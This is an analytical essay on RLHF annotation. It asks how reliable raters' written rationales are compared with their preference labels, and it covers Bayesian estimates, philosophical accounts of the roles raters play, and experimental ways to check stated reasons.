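Wang and colleagues trained a reward model to match raters' reasons. They describe their aim as matching the human reasoning process, which treats the rationales as reports of how raters reached their judgments. Their procedure is better suited to treating rationales as arguments for a judgment, because it keeps concrete points and discards generic subjective statements, even though "I just liked this one more" may be the most accurate report a rater can give. Their model beat similar models trained only on labels by 3 and 7 percent on two standard tests, but good arguments could produce this gain even if none of them had influenced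 a rater.

A training gain also doesn't show that the reasons were necessary. In *Reason-guided Human Reward Modeling for Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), three people compared recordings of trained agents without knowing how each had been trained. Adding reasons to the preference data raised agents' average score in these comparisons from 33 to 65 percent in one setting and from 23 to 67 percent in another. But when training also used regularization, a constraint on what the reward model can learn, adding reasons made little difference.

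### How much a cited reason tells a developer

The value of a rationale as a report depends on how often raters cite a factor when it drove the choice, and how often they cite it when it didn't. Suppose that accuracy drives half of all choices, and that raters cite it in 90 percent of the cases where it did and 70 percent of those where it did not. Then

Pr(accuracy was a driver | cited) = (0.5 × 0.9) / (0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.7) ≈ 0.56

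Reading "more accurate" raises the probability only from 50 to about 56 percent. A note that doesn't mention accuracy is more informative, because it lowers the probability to 25 percent.

Length would probably show the opposite pattern, since raters seldom give it as a reason. If length also drives half of choices, and raters cite it in 20 percent of those choices and 2 percent of the others, a citation raises the probability that length drove the choice from 50 to about 91 percent, while the lack of one lowers it only to about 45 percent. A stated reason therefore deserves more trust when people rarely give it falsely than when they give it almost automatically.

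These errors don't cancel out in a large dataset. In the accuracy example, 80 percent of the notes cite accuracy, though it drove only half of the choices. A developer who knew how often raters cite accuracy in each kind of case could correct for this:

share driven by accuracy = (0.8 − 0.7) / (0.9 − 0.7) = 0.5

The correction is sensitive to the assumed rates at which raters cite accuracy. If they actually cite it in 75 percent of the cases where it did not drive the choice, the same notes imply that it drove only a third of choices. The developer can't estimate these rates from the notes and would need an experiment.

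### When the label and the rationale conflict

Sometimes a rater picks the longer answer and then writes that the shorter one explains things better. The developer has to decide how to interpret the conflict between her choice and her stated reason.

People can often recognize a better answer without being able to list what makes it better, which is one reason to trust the label. In *JudgmentBench*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had a language model produce work for 30 legal tasks at three intended levels of quality. Practicing attorneys scored the results against criteria fixed in advance and compared them in pairs. The comparisons matched the intended order 67 percent of the time, and the scores matched it 54 percent of the time. The comparisons also took less than half as long.

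This is good evidence for comparisons over those particular criteria, but it doesn't directly test labels against rationales, because other legal experts wrote the criteria and the attorneys were not stating their own reasons. The researchers also created the quality levels by changing the prompt, and general polish may have been easier to see in a comparison than in a list of separate points.

One reason to trust a rationale over a label is that the label can record a slip, a misreading or a reaction to the answer's length, and may even record the rater's mood. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026), in *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, suggest that stressful or distressing work could gradually shift raters' preferences, though they present this as a possibility to audit for. A reviewer can at least check a specific rationale, and if it correctly identifies a serious error in the answer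 the rater picked, the label is probably wrong by the rater's own standard.

A rater's note explaining her label can be wrong, and so can the label, so it seems best to treat both as fallible evidence. They are not independent, because people tend to defend what they have chosen. Suppose that 80 percent of labels are right, meaning that they favor the answer the rater would pick after careful reflection. Suppose also that her note supports her label 95 percent of the time when the label is right and 80 percent of the time when it is wrong. A supporting note then raises the probability that the label is right from 80 percent to only about 83 percent, while a conflicting note lowers it to 50 percent.

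Developers therefore gain more by investigating the conflicts than by counting the agreements. *LegalRewardBench* (2026), a test of reward models on legal questions, excludes cases with a related conflict. Legal annotators write criteria, an automatic procedure scores the answers, and an annotator checks the resulting preference against the criteria. The researchers keep only the pairs on which the annotator and the scores agree. This is reasonable for a test that needs clear answers, but applying the same rule to training data would discard many of the hard cases, where developers most need to know what people want.

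### Why the rater was asked

How to settle a conflict also depends on what the developer wanted from the rater. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, the philosopher Steve Coyne (2026) distinguishes three roles that raters can play. He mainly recommends ways to choose, instruct and check raters and to combine their judgments, but the roles also affect how to handle conflicting notes.

In the extension role, raters stand in for designers who don't have time to judge every case. The designers can overrule a rater they disagree with, so they can settle a conflict by reading the two answers themselves. The rater's note mainly helps them check whether she understood the guidelines.

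In the evidence role, her judgment is evidence about something else. If the question is whether a medication dose is correct, the developer should treat her note as an argument and have someone check it. If the question is what a community finds offensive, her reaction is part of the evidence, and a clumsy explanation doesn't discredit it. The developer would still want to know whether she reacted to the content or to something irrelevant, such as length.

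When raters serve as an authority, they represent the wider population and have some right to decide. A developer who discards their labels because he finds their reasons weak takes back a decision he had handed to them. He can ask a rater whether she clicked the wrong answer, but he shouldn't pick the other answer for her.

Developers often leave the raters' role unclear. Coyne classes OpenAI's 2022 InstructGPT project mainly as extension, because its researchers said they were aligning the model to their own preferences and screened raters partly for agreement with them. Yet they instructed raters to ensure that answers were "helpful, truthful, and harmless." A rater could judge this by company policy, her own view or the community's. If she gives "more helpful" as her reason, her note doesn't show whose standard she applied, even if it is sincere.

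Coyne also warns that developers can appear to share responsibility with raters while keeping control. Filtering labels by the quality of their rationales could have this effect if the developer claims that the public decided.

Coyne mainly recommends splitting judgments into separate questions and using the role that suits each one. In the two answers about rice, the storage time is a factual matter, so a developer should consult a reliable source. The best length for an answer is largely a matter of style, and he thinks designers' own preferences carry considerable weight there. The rater judged both questions with a single click, but she addressed only the factual one in her note.

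### Whether preferences are the right target

Even a perfect record of what drove each choice might be the wrong thing for a developer to train on. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that a preference is only an ordering of options, which people construct from their values and reasons. The ordering alone gives little guidance about new cases. They propose modeling a decision in three steps, of which a label records only the last: a person evaluates the options by separate standards, weighs those evaluations against each other where she can, and then decides.

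Tan and colleagues argue that raters' comparisons are mostly judgments of how well an answer meets a standard such as harmlessness, and that a developer should use them to learn the standard. In their view, the target should be standards appropriate to an AI system's role, which the people affected would negotiate and agree on. They also note that reasons can justify an action even if, as some psychologists hold, they don't usually cause it. A rationale can therefore be a good statement of a standard even if it is a poor report of what drove the rater's judgment.

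Even accurate reports are not enough to settle what a model should do. In one of their examples, most users say they would enjoy a model that writes copyrighted short stories. The users may be entirely right about that, but copyright holders have a claim too.

This argument makes rationales more important, but it doesn't make them ground truth. Nearly every rater will endorse accuracy and clarity, but few will write how much clarity they would give up for a little more accuracy, a trade-off that labels contain some information about. A two-word note also falls far short of a standard that the people affected have discussed and agreed on. Tan and colleagues say the preferences developers collect are information about what people care about, and the same seems true of rationales.

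### Ways to check and improve rationales

A developer can ask raters to write their criteria before they see the answers. This should stop raters from fitting their criteria to an answer they already like. For *RubricBench* (2026), people write 2 to 10 yes-or-no criteria from the user's request alone. For example, a request for a walking tour for elderly people implies rest breaks and accessible routes.

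Researchers have tried using criteria set in advance for preference judgments, but the attorneys' results suggest that a fixed list can miss things people notice when they compare answers. That study did not test whether setting criteria in advance makes people's explanations more accurate. A sensible compromise might be to let raters add a criterion after seeing the answers, and record that they added it late.

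Raters could also score how much each item on a list mattered to their judgment. People did this well for homes and less well for films, but those studies did not use AI answers. *Rethinking Human Preference Evaluation of LLM Rationales* (2025) comes closer to testing this on AI output. Annotators scored rationales on listed attributes, and the researchers estimated how much each attribute contributed to which rationale people preferred. These estimates are something like fitted weights, but they don't show whether people can report their own weights for AI answers. Any test of that should include length on the list.

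The most direct check on a cited reason is still to edit the answers, by adding an error or changing the length, and see whether preferences change. Doing this for a sample of notes would help estimate how often raters cite accuracy when it affects their judgment and how often they cite it when it doesn't, but only for groups of raters, not for individuals.

Researchers already use such edits on AI systems. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (2025) trains reward models on answers in which a language model has changed one attribute and preserved the rest. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) doesn't treat explanations of language models' behavior as ground truth, but tests them by editing the prompt. It counts a claim about an edit as true if the edit changed how often the behavior occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points.

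Edits can fail too. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), a small language model wrote two answers for each of 500 health conversations, one meant to meet a criterion and one meant to violate it. A second small model, acting as judge, reversed its verdict as expected in only 37.7 percent of the pairs. The researchers conclude that the judge often ignored whether the answer met the criterion. Some answers may also not have met or violated the criterion as intended, although the researchers did a qualitative check. None of these studies used edits to check a human rater's stated reason.

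In a small trial reported in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people compared the same AI answers again after three days and favored the same answer in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. They did so 73.9 percent of the time when they had first called one answer much better, and 58.6 percent when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, that difference could easily be chance, but the researchers used only the strong preferences to test their models.

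People in that study could add notes, and comparing them across sessions would be a useful extension. If a rater switches answers between sessions but writes "more accurate" both times, the phrase probably doesn't explain much. Consistency is a limited check, though, because a rater who always favors length will be very consistent. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that repetition also can't reveal that one rater takes "helpful" to mean informative while another takes it to mean emotionally supportive. A written explanation could reveal that difference, even if it isn't reliable evidence of what caused the label.

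Finally, a developer could show raters the weights fitted to their judgments. People have sometimes recognized their own weights among other people's, and have improved a model's predictions by correcting its guesses about their moral choices. The studies that found this did not use comparisons of AI answers. A trial with raters should show some of them another person's weights, to check whether they would accept any plausible description of themselves.

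The feedback would be most useful when it surprises the rater. A rater who reported a weight of 20 for length and learns that her fitted weight is 70 might decide that she does want longer answers. Or she might say that length had misled her and ask to see some of the pairs again.
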